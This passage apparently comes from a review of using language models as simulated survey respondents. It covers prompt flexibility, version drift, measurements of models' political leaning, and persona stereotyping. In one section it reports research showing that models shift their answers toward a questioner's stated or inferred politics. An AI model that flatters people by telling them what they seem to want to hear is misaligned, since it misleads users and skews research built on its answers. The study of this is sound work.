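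Their advice on how to spend a budget agrees with the variance calculation. In a comparison of sneakers with boots, the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, with 10 personas, five wordings and five repeats, produced a significant difference in 47% of trials. Quadrupling the repeats raised that to 52%, while quadrupling the wordings raised it to 85%. Helm and Priebe varied the message and kept the persona fixed. The same test should work for different persona templates if each is tried with both messages, but that still needs checking.

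### Choosing among prompts

Prompt wording can cause accidental error, but a researcher can also try several prompts and report the one with the most convincing result, perhaps without seeing this as a problem. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much freedom researchers have.

The first study used real answers from 85 people to two psychological scales, which had a correlation of 0.26. One measures the belief that people generally get what they deserve, and the other compares gut feelings towards European Americans and African Americans. Cummins simulated the same people in 252 ways by combining nine models, run at different temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, with three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of dividing the questions among prompts.

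The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong positive relationship, a negative one or none, each from a defensible set-up. Even small changes to the set-up could alter the result. With GPT-3.5, detailed demographics and one question per prompt, the correlation was 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. Random variation in the models' output is probably not the main cause of the spread, since the set-ups with a temperature of 0 alone covered the full range.

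The human correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into halves, the correlations in the two halves differed by a median of 0.24. The simulated correlations differed from those in a human half by 0.26. By this measure, a typical set-up was roughly as informative as a second survey of about 40 people, which is better than the extreme results suggest.

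A researcher who picks the best set-up after the fact learns very little. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one set-up came closer to the first half of the human sample than the second half did, as one would expect with so many attempts. The most successful set-up used a small GPT-5 model, no demographic information and a separate prompt for each scale. Its prompts did not distinguish one person from another, so any correlation between the two scales must have come from chance.

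Good results on one measure did not carry over to others either. More demographic detail generally helped the models rank people on each scale, but the best correlation with the real ranking was only 0.40. The set-ups that ranked people better on the first scale also had slightly larger errors in the relationship between the scales.

Cummins then applied the same approach to Argyle and colleagues' third study, in which GPT-3 had reproduced the associations between survey answers very closely. Across 66 alternative set-ups, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The original finding may well be right for its own set-up, but it does not extend to silicon samples in general.

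### Changes between model versions

Even a researcher who fixes all of these choices may get different results a few months later, because developers update their models. Taday Morocho and colleagues cite earlier research that found simulated answers to be unstable across updates. In that research, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo answered as American survey respondents, rating their warmth toward social groups from 0 to 100, with identical prompts in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were close to April's. OpenAI updated the model on June 25, and in July the lowest ratings were higher and the highest somewhat lower. The model's name had not changed, so a researcher who recorded only the name could not have explained the difference.

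Newer versions are not reliably better either. Shor and colleagues compared the toplines of many models with the real ones on their 30 policy questions. Three pairs of successive versions had these median errors, in percentage points:

| Earlier version | Error | Later version | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.7 | Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 12.6 | Mistral Small 24B | 7.1 |
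| Phi-3 14B | 8.1 | Phi-4 14B | 9.1 |

Gemini's topline figures were equal across versions, but its median error within party groups rose from 16.3 to 21.7 points. A team that checked only the topline after switching versions would have missed this increase. Shor and colleagues conclude that models have improved too slowly to suggest that these problems will disappear by themselves.

Commercial developers often offer dated versions of a model, such as the August 6, 2024 version of GPT-4o that Cummins used. These at least let a researcher state exactly which model produced the data. An open-weight model stays the same for as long as someone keeps a copy. Neither precaution helps a researcher choose which model to use. When Helm and Priebe compared sneakers with boots, the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model favoured sneakers, while the Qwen model of the same size favoured boots.

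## The political leaning of models' own answers

Models also differ in how they answer political questions. A model's default opinions are the answers it gives when the prompt describes no respondent. They matter for a silicon sample because a leaning in the model can carry over to many synthetic respondents at once. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses "opinions" to mean views that a model reflects, without assuming that it holds any.

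Researchers measure models' default opinions in four main ways. They give models political quizzes, compare models' answers to poll questions with those of real groups, judge the slant of longer texts that models write, or have people from both parties rate such texts. The methods often give different results for the same model.

### Political quizzes

The Political Compass Test, a popular choice, has 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The result is a position on an economic axis (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian).

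In January 2023, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte reported that ChatGPT fell in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass test. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this and 11 other studies that used the test. Hartmann and colleagues had tried five variants of it, and GPT-3.5 stayed in the same quadrant each time, though it moved much nearer the centre when they negated the statements. Motoki and colleagues put the statements in 100 random orders and found that the results varied substantially.

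The quiz also has more statements for which agreement scores as right-wing than left-wing. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 of the first kind and 20 of the second. On their scale from −2 to 2, a respondent who chose plain "agree" every time would score (36 − 20)/62, or 0.26 to the right, so a habit of agreeing can't explain why models score on the left. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz by citing David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on other political tests. This finding supports the direction of the models' lean more than their exact position.

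### Comparing models with groups of Americans

Santurkar and colleagues wanted a human yardstick. Their question set, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from 15 of Pew's American Trends Panel polls, along with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, using first-token extraction and leaving refusals out. The score for how well two sets of answers match is

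A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − WD(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1)],

where the sum runs over the questions q in the set Q. D₁ and D₂ are two distributions of answers, such as a model's and those of liberals, and N is the number of options. WD is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps along the scale that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose everyone in a group answers "A great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "A fair amount" is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always answers "Not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. Total variation distance would be the same for both models.

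The table compares davinci, an OpenAI base model, with three instruction-tuned models from the same series.

| Model | Match with conservatives | Match with liberals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.001 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.707 | 0.715 | 0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.683 | 0.721 | 0.038 |

The difference grew with each version, but the last model, text-davinci-003, matched liberals less well than the base model did. Its answers had become more uniform as well as more liberal. On most questions it put over 99% of the probability on one option, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%. Real Democrats are more divided than that, and Santurkar and colleagues describe the model's answers as close to a caricature. On religion, however, the model was closest to conservatives.

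All 60 groups resembled the American public more closely than any of the nine models did. The base models' closeness to particular groups means less, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that it mostly reflects how divided each group is.

### When the model doesn't have to choose

Röttger and colleagues raised the main objection to these measurements, that the test's format produces much of the result. In ten of the twelve studies they reviewed, the prompt pressed the model to pick one of the quiz's options. When they gave the quiz to ten models without that pressure, at a temperature of zero, three of the four GPT models never picked an option and the fourth did so once. Even the model that picked options most often, a version of Mistral 7b, failed to pick one for about a quarter of the statements.

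They then read 100 of the replies that had picked no option. In 95%, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. It argued for both sides in 63% and for one side in 22%, and refused to answer in only 6%. They argue that if a model takes a side only when forced to, that side is poor evidence of its values.

The effect of pressure varied by model. Some prompts only told the model to pick an option, while others added "or I will lose my job". Under every such prompt, GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the statements, while GPT-4 gave valid answers to few or none. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned the job.

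Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. Röttger and colleagues introduced the statements in ten ways that meant the same thing. When they asked how GPT-3.5 "perceives" the statements, it scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. The gap between these results is larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's own chart for the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing with 23 of the 62 statements depending on the wording, and Mistral did so with 14.

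Finally, they had both models write free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Most of the changes on economic questions were to the right (67% for GPT-3.5 and 70% for Mistral), and most of those on social questions were in the libertarian direction. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement, so a habit of agreeing with multiple-choice statements may explain the reversals better than a second set of political views.

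Part of this criticism does not apply to the direction of the leaning. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten multiple-choice wordings, and they answered some statements the same way however the researchers asked. It is therefore safer to say that GPT-3.5 leaned left on this quiz than to say how far left it was or what it would write in a blog post.

The objection that the format is unrealistic is also weaker for silicon samples. People rarely ask a model multiple-choice questions in chat, but a simulated survey consists of them, and its topline results are calculated from the forced answers. Sensitivity to paraphrase remains as much a problem for surveys as for quizzes.

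### Who the model thinks is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the older tests in April 2026 with six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Political Compass Test, a shorter Pew quiz and 1,540 Pew questions selected as in OpinionQA. All six models leaned left on all three. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57–63% of the Pew questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

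The researchers then put one sentence before the question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." On the 500 most partisan questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the sentence named a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose to 85–93%. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

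Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to give people the answers they seem to want. They asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear on 30 of the most partisan questions. With no identity in the prompt, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican answer 11% of the time. When asked to describe the questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. A standard test may therefore partly measure the politics that a model attributes to the tester.

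The experiment is good evidence that the asker's stated politics affect a model's answers, but weaker evidence that the default leaning arises because the model imagines an academic is asking. Introducing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree increased the distance from Democrats' answers by only about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican on the same questions. A model could also read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably accounts for some of the shift, and they don't claim that the leaning would vanish under a truly neutral prompt.

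### The laboratories' own tests

Companies that build models prefer to test longer replies. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal questions to charged conservative ones. GPT-5 graded the replies from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
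- amplifying that view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

OpenAI gives worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107 for the older models o3 and GPT-4o, and says that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies show signs of political bias, partly because few conversations are politically slanted. The overall score measures how biased a reply is but not in which direction, so it can't show whether a model leans left. The one finding about direction is that charged liberal prompts made replies less objective than charged conservative ones did.

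Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair ask for help, and they are written from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful and thorough.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
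| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which ask for balance on political topics, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist, objects in *AI's Political Architecture* that both companies let their own models decide what counts as bias, and reports that these grades often differ from ordinary Americans' judgments. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two models can agree and still miss the same biases. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they recognised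 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

A high score on this test of even-handedness, even from a perfect grader, doesn't show that a model's survey answers will be balanced. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still choose the left-wing option when it has to pick one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, yet in Törnberg and Schimmel's study it scored about −1.1 on the Political Compass Test, well to the left on a scale that ends at −2.

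### Ratings by people of both parties

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the political slant of replies from 24 models on 30 political topics, without showing them the models' names. Across 180,126 evaluations, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

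*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' replies. Republicans saw this slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in models from seven. The perceived slant was strongest for OpenAI, at four times that of Google, and second strongest for Elon Musk's xAI. When the researchers repeated the study in late summer 2025, Americans rated xAI's Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, and only Gemini had no noticeable slant.

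Because members of both parties agreed, the result is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. It is still a measure of perception, and Hall accepts that a correct statement may not always seem neutral. The study also found that telling a model to take a neutral stance reduced the perceived slant of its chat replies, and people rated those replies higher in quality.

### Tests of models from 2026

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested six newer models for the Washington Post with questions from the same researchers. Each model could use at most 30 words per answer. Schaul checked by hand whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

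| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

With about 30 questions, the gap between Claude and Grok is a single answer. OpenAI told the newspaper it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said Claude normally has more room for context. The short limit makes balance harder, but Gemini still presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

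Grok gave very different answers in October, when Convovo, a research and design studio, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races. Each model was asked about each race three times, with web search on. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Convovo told the models to give one name and not to hedge. GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of the answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok chose the Republican in 92%.

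Those percentages exclude refusals and choices of other candidates. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, reports that GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times, out of 1,437 answers each, and that some answers named other candidates. When all answers are counted, GPT chose Democrats 75% of the time and Grok chose Republicans 66% of the time.

The web searches may also have influenced the choice. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts from Musk's network X in 41%. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Convovo made both changes at once, so the cause is unclear, but Grok's 92% can't simply be its default opinion without search.

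The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer Convovo's question. In an audit by Princeton researchers, 160 Americans asked election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts just before the November midterms. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. Silicon samples normally come from the developer interface, without a user's history, so Convovo's set-up resembles them more than the app does.

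European tests place most models nearer the middle. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports an analysis of 148,000 texts by six models on 107 Swedish political issues. Five models usually ended up near the centre of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. *Researchers* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports that all the chatbots in a Danish study scored at or left of the centre on a test designed for election candidates.

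*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) shows that models' measured political leaning can depend on the test, even within one country. The 66 models leaned left on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire with 75 policy questions, but when they voted on actual Swiss referendums, they agreed most with two parties of the centre and centre-right. Two models voted "no" on 83–94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which suggests a bias against change rather than a political leaning. Some answers also changed with the language of the question. Mistral's answers were consistent across languages only 50% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4.

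### Possible causes

A slant in the internet text that models learn from would explain why models from rival companies lean the same way. The Decoder suggests this is one reason Grok gave left-leaning answers in the Post's test, and adds that Grok may have learned from other chatbots' output. But davinci, which had learned only from text, matched liberals and conservatives equally well. This is only weak evidence against a slant in the text, because base models such as davinci spread their answers so evenly that a slant might not have shown.

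The political leaning may also come from the people who rate replies during instruction tuning. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. OpenAI's raters for an early tuned model were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65, an age group that all nine models matched poorly. The growing difference between liberals and conservatives in the davinci series fits this account. However, text-ada-001, a small tuned model, was slightly closer to conservatives (0.707) than to liberals (0.696), so tuning did not always produce a liberal leaning. Santurkar and colleagues also caution that the identities of the raters for OpenAI's commercial models are not public.

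Developers use raters' choices to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's replies during further training. The reward model could magnify a slight preference among the raters, or reward something that merely tends to accompany the replies they liked. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that raters prefer agreement, and that training on their choices teaches models to adapt to the user's apparent politics. Their results fit this idea, but they tested only finished models, so they couldn't separate the raters' influence from the reward model's. Separating the two would require using a reward model to score left-wing and right-wing versions of the same reply.

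Developers also set rules about which political questions a model should avoid. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude since early 2024 to discuss controversial topics without taking sides. Such rules could create a leaning if models declined to give right-wing answers more often than left-wing ones. The effect must have been small on multiple-choice polls, since Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1–2% in the tuned models. Refusals better explain why the same model seems opinionated in one format but declines to answer in another.

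A company can also steer particular answers. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Musk's view, and The Decoder infers that someone intervened. Sakhawat and colleagues found closed models more culturally progressive than open-weight ones. Company policy could explain this, though the two kinds of model differ in many other ways.

The last explanation is that accurate answers sometimes favour one party. The Decoder argues that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with the scientific consensus, so a truthful model would score as left-leaning on those questions. This can't account for the whole pattern, because some models also took left-leaning positions on questions that facts inform but don't settle. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty, and GPT-5.5 also favoured abolishing the electoral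 college.

These causes can operate together, and the published tests mostly examine finished models. Identifying the source would require measuring one model's leaning after each stage of training, with a method that also works on the base model.

### What counts as neutral

Any claim that a model leans left assumes a neutral point, and the tests use different ones. The Political Compass Test uses the middle of its own scale. Törnberg and Schimmel compare a model's distance from Democrats with its distance from Republicans, Anthropic looks for equal treatment of opposing requests, and Westwood and colleagues ask whether readers notice a slant. President Trump's order against "woke AI" demands chatbots free of political bias, but Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the order's definition of neutrality points towards supporting the government's position on contentious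 issues.

Presenting both sides is not obviously neutral either. According to Schaul, many scholars regard a middle position as a position too, and one that tends to help the stronger side. Gemini was the only model in that test to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory. A model near the centre of Swedish or Danish politics could also seem left-wing to an American.

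A silicon sample needs a different standard from a chatbot because it should match the human benchmark, however one-sided that is. If 70% of the public supports a policy, a model that splits its answers equally is politically balanced but underestimates support by 20 points. Making a model's default opinions more neutral can therefore make a simulated survey less accurate. Whether the model's leaning persists when it is given a persona is a separate question, which matters especially for errors in simulated Republicans' answers.

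## Exaggerated party and group differences in simulated respondents

Every prompt in a silicon sample describes a person, so the errors depend on how the model combines its default opinions with that description. The description may move the model only part of the way from its default towards the person's views, so some of its original leaning remains. Or the model may replace its default with a stereotype of the person's group.

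Suppose 80% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a policy, the two parties are the same size, and a model prompted without a persona answers in favor of the policy 90% of the time.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Topline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80% | 45% | 35 points | 62.5% |
| Everyone shifts 10 points towards the default | 90% | 55% | 35 points | 72.5% |
| The persona moves the model 60% of the way | 84% | 63% | 21 points | 73.5% |
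| Stereotype | 95% | 10% | 85 points | 52.5% |

If some of the model's own leaning remains, both parties' answers err in the same direction, and the gap between them stays the same or shrinks. Stereotyping pushes the parties' answers apart. Researchers need the direction of each error as well as its size to distinguish the two explanations, because Republicans have the larger error both when the persona moves the model only part of the way (18 points, against 4 for Democrats) and when it produces a stereotype (35 against 15).

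### Errors by party

Shor and colleagues measured errors by party on their 30 policy questions, using the profiles of 17,673 people from the Cooperative Election Study. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the median error was about 29 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, but only 9 for the whole sample. The table gives the median errors of some newer models, in percentage points.

| Model | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
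|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 8.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 13.0 | 14.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

In all 31 models, the median error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats, ranging from 19.0 to 33.8 points for Republicans and from 8.4 to 20.8 for Democrats. GPT-5 mini had the smallest error for Republicans but a larger one than most models for independents. None of these models is among the strongest at the end of 2026, so the figures may not describe current systems.

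Shor and colleagues also conclude that models do much worse on rarer groups, such as Black Republicans, but their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo only partly support this. The median error was similar for Black Republicans (27.3 points) and white Republicans (28.8 points). But the majority of simulated respondents seems to have taken the same side as the real majority on only half the issues for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for white Republicans. The sample had only 121 Black Republicans, so chance could have affected both results.

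### More than a leftward pull

Most models lean left by default, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's results suggest that the persona's failure to remove this lean is not the main reason for the larger errors for Republicans. Its mean errors were 17.6 points for Democrats, 16.7 for independents and 29.5 for Republicans. If the errors for all three groups had been in the same direction on every issue, the mean error for the whole sample would have been their weighted average, 20.6 points. It was 10.3, so about half of the error cancelled out between the parties.

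Cancelling could also mean the model made the parties too similar. To check the direction, Shor and colleagues used all 30 answers to give each real and synthetic respondent a single left–right score. The draft doesn't explain the signs in its results table, but if negative means left, 25 of 27 models placed Democrats too far left and Republicans too far right. On that reading, the distance between the parties grew by 94% in GPT-5 mini and by more than 250% in Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

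On this measure, Democrats' scores rather than Republicans' were further from the real ones in most models (18 of 27). The two measures may differ because stereotyping causes larger errors in percentages when a group is divided. A model that gives 95% support for a group whose real support is 90% is off by 5 points, while one that gives 5% for a group whose real support is 45% is off by 40. If Republicans were more divided than Democrats on these 30 issues, equally strong stereotypes would produce larger errors for Republicans. Shor and colleagues did not test this.

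The earlier experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo's ratings of social groups changed after an update also found that simulated answers were too extreme. The model answered as 7,530 respondents from the American National Election Studies. Synthetic Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did. Synthetic Republicans were also too extreme, especially Black Republicans. The differences were often 10 to 20 points on the 100-point scale.

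The direction of error also varies. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) summarises research by Boelaert and colleagues, who found strong biases whose direction changed unpredictably from topic to topic. GPT-3's simulated 2020 electorate was more Republican than the real one.

The simulated gap between parties depends partly on what the persona includes. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) simulated Democrats and Republicans on a social network with GPT-4o mini. With full personas, the gap between their feelings towards the two parties was larger than in the real survey. Removing the marker for partisan hostility from the personas brought the gap down to the real level, and removing more markers took it below that. A researcher who knows the real gap can therefore find a persona that reproduces it, but this gives little reason to trust the same persona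 on a question without a benchmark.

The models may well still lean somewhat left in addition to stereotyping. The same paper cites evidence that models caricature right-leaning users more often than left-leaning ones. But the data do not fit a model that only makes every simulated respondent more liberal.

### Unexpected combinations of traits

Stereotyping should cause the most trouble when a person doesn't fit the stereotype. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) calls a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely, such as a liberal who wants more military spending. Such people are common. In a Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

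Liu and colleagues gave seven models personas that combined a group and an opinion, such as "political liberal" and a view on military spending, and asked for statements that this person would agree with. They generated 50 statements per persona. GPT-4 labeled whether each statement supported the opinion in the prompt, and its labels closely matched those of human raters (an F1 of 96.3%). The table gives the share of statements that supported the opinion, averaged over the models.

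| Type of group | Opinion only | Expected combination | Unexpected combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Black and white people | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Women and men | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average difference between expected and unexpected combinations was 9.7 percentage points. Adding a group that fitted the opinion made almost no difference, while adding a political label that didn't fit lowered the share by about 16 points. The model failed in this way even though the prompt stated the opinion outright. In a simulated survey, the model usually has to infer the opinion from the stereotype alone.

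The problem was worst in small models. The 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 fell from 90.0% to 63.8% on political personas, while GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 100% to 83.5%. Tuning on human preferences made models better at expressing the requested opinions. The improvement was larger for opinions associated with liberals and women, which suggests some leaning remains.

Liu and colleagues also compared each model's default answer to the original survey question with the side it expressed more reliably when given a persona. The two matched 51.5% of the time, barely above chance. A model's default opinions therefore poorly predict which personas it will get wrong, at least in written statements.

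Newer evidence is limited. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem with three small open models and personas from Pew surveys. With a prompt alone, the models chose the real person's answer 27% to 29% of the time on average. On political questions, all three scored exactly 13.8%, which suggests that they gave the same answers whatever the persona. Further training raised the average to between 38% and 41%. The main results don't separate expected from unexpected combinations, so they can't be used to check the 9.7-point difference.

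### Measuring over-determination

Stereotyping makes a group label too good a predictor of opinion. Researchers call this over-determination, and a common way to measure it is eta-squared, the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = Σ n_g (ȳ_g − ȳ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)².

The numerator sums over groups, where group g has n_g members and an average answer of ȳ_g, and ȳ is the average of the whole sample. The denominator sums over individual answers yᵢ. An η² of 0 means that all groups have the same average, and an η² of 1 means that everyone within a group gives the same answer and answers differ between groups.

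If 55% of one group and 45% of an equally large group support a policy, and support is coded as 1 and opposition as 0, each group's mean is 0.05 from the overall mean of 0.5. The variance between groups is then 0.05², or 0.0025, and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Their ratio, η², is 0.01. If a model puts the groups at 95% and 5%, η² rises to 0.45²/0.25, or 0.81. The topline is 50% in both cases, so a researcher who checked only the topline would find no error.

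In this example, η² is the square of the gap between the groups, so a gap nine times as large gives an η² 81 times as large. Ratios of η² therefore make the differences in opinion seem larger than they are.

Chen and colleagues calculated η² for real and simulated respondents in two surveys. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, with data from 2016 to 2024, and 16 questions from the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries. They calculated the human η² from the full data sets, which covered 14,704 and 91,774 people respectively. For the simulated η², they generated about 100 respondents per question with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Their stereotyping index is the difference between the model's η² and the human η².

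The most extreme result was for confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among real Americans and up to 67% in the models' answers. In a two-group example like the one above, that would be a gap of 82 points instead of 12. Among real people, the share with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. On whether men should work while women look after the home, political views explained about 10% of the variation among real people and 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

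Most results were much less extreme. The median stereotyping index was between 0.03 and 0.10 on the American survey and between 0.03 and 0.14 on the international one, excluding one set-up with mostly unreadable output. Larger models did no better, as Sonnet scored higher on the index than Haiku, and the larger Llama had the highest median on the international survey. Cramér's V, which treats the answers as unordered categories, gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on turning answers into numbers.

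Some of the median excess may come from the small synthetic samples. Even if k groups don't differ at all, chance produces an average η² of about (k − 1)/(n − 1) in a sample of n. With seven political categories and 100 respondents, that is about 6%. The real figures have almost no such error because they are based on thousands of people. The error in the synthetic samples is large enough to matter for the medians, unless the calculation corrected for it, but far too small to explain the results on banks and gender roles.

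Suchecki and Florès avoid this problem with a larger sample and a stricter method. They built 14,000 personas from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini answer 15 questions. The personas listed 31 traits, including 21 personal values, but no party or ideology. The researchers then predicted the answers from the traits, testing only on respondents left out of the fitting.

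The traits accounted for 19% of the variation in real people's answers. On the same human scale, they produced 2.4 times as much variation in GPT-5 mini's answers and 3.2 times as much in Gemini's, so over-determination isn't limited to American parties.

The models also relied on different traits than people did. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini and about 70% in GPT-5 mini, compared with a third among people, while country mattered less than it did among people. The values came directly before the question in every prompt, which may have increased their influence. When the researchers hid the three most influential traits from GPT-5 mini, about half of the variation due to the persona disappeared. The model relied somewhat more on the remaining traits, but this made up for only 14% to 19% of what the hidden ones had contributed. Leaving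 out a loaded trait such as party may therefore reduce stereotyping but not end it, because the model can still stereotype people by their other traits.

A persona can also have too little effect, as it did in the two small models that Taday Morocho and colleagues tested. Capable models with informative personas usually show over-determination, but a researcher still has to check each trait.

### Choosing the wrong target group

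Chen and colleagues also calculated how these errors would affect a company or campaign that uses synthetic respondents to decide which group to target. For each question and trait, they measured the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, the gap between the highest and lowest shares, and which group had the highest share.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single answers | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
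|---|---|---|
| Median gap between groups, compared with the real gap | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Wrong group came first | 50% of cases | 72% of cases |

For the other models, the median gap was between 1.3 and 4.7 times the real one. The models also showed large gaps between groups that hardly differ. On 28% of the international comparisons, Sonnet showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 or less, and in two other models the share reached 41%. One model showed a 74-point gap between education levels on whether the government should provide for everyone, when the real gap was under 5 points.

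Small samples also exaggerate these figures, because the gap between the highest and lowest of several noisy percentages tends to be too large. Choosing the wrong group does little harm if the groups hardly differ, but a simulated gap of 74 points where the real one is 5 could lead a campaign to spend its whole budget on a division that does not exist.

### Too little variation and wrong regressions

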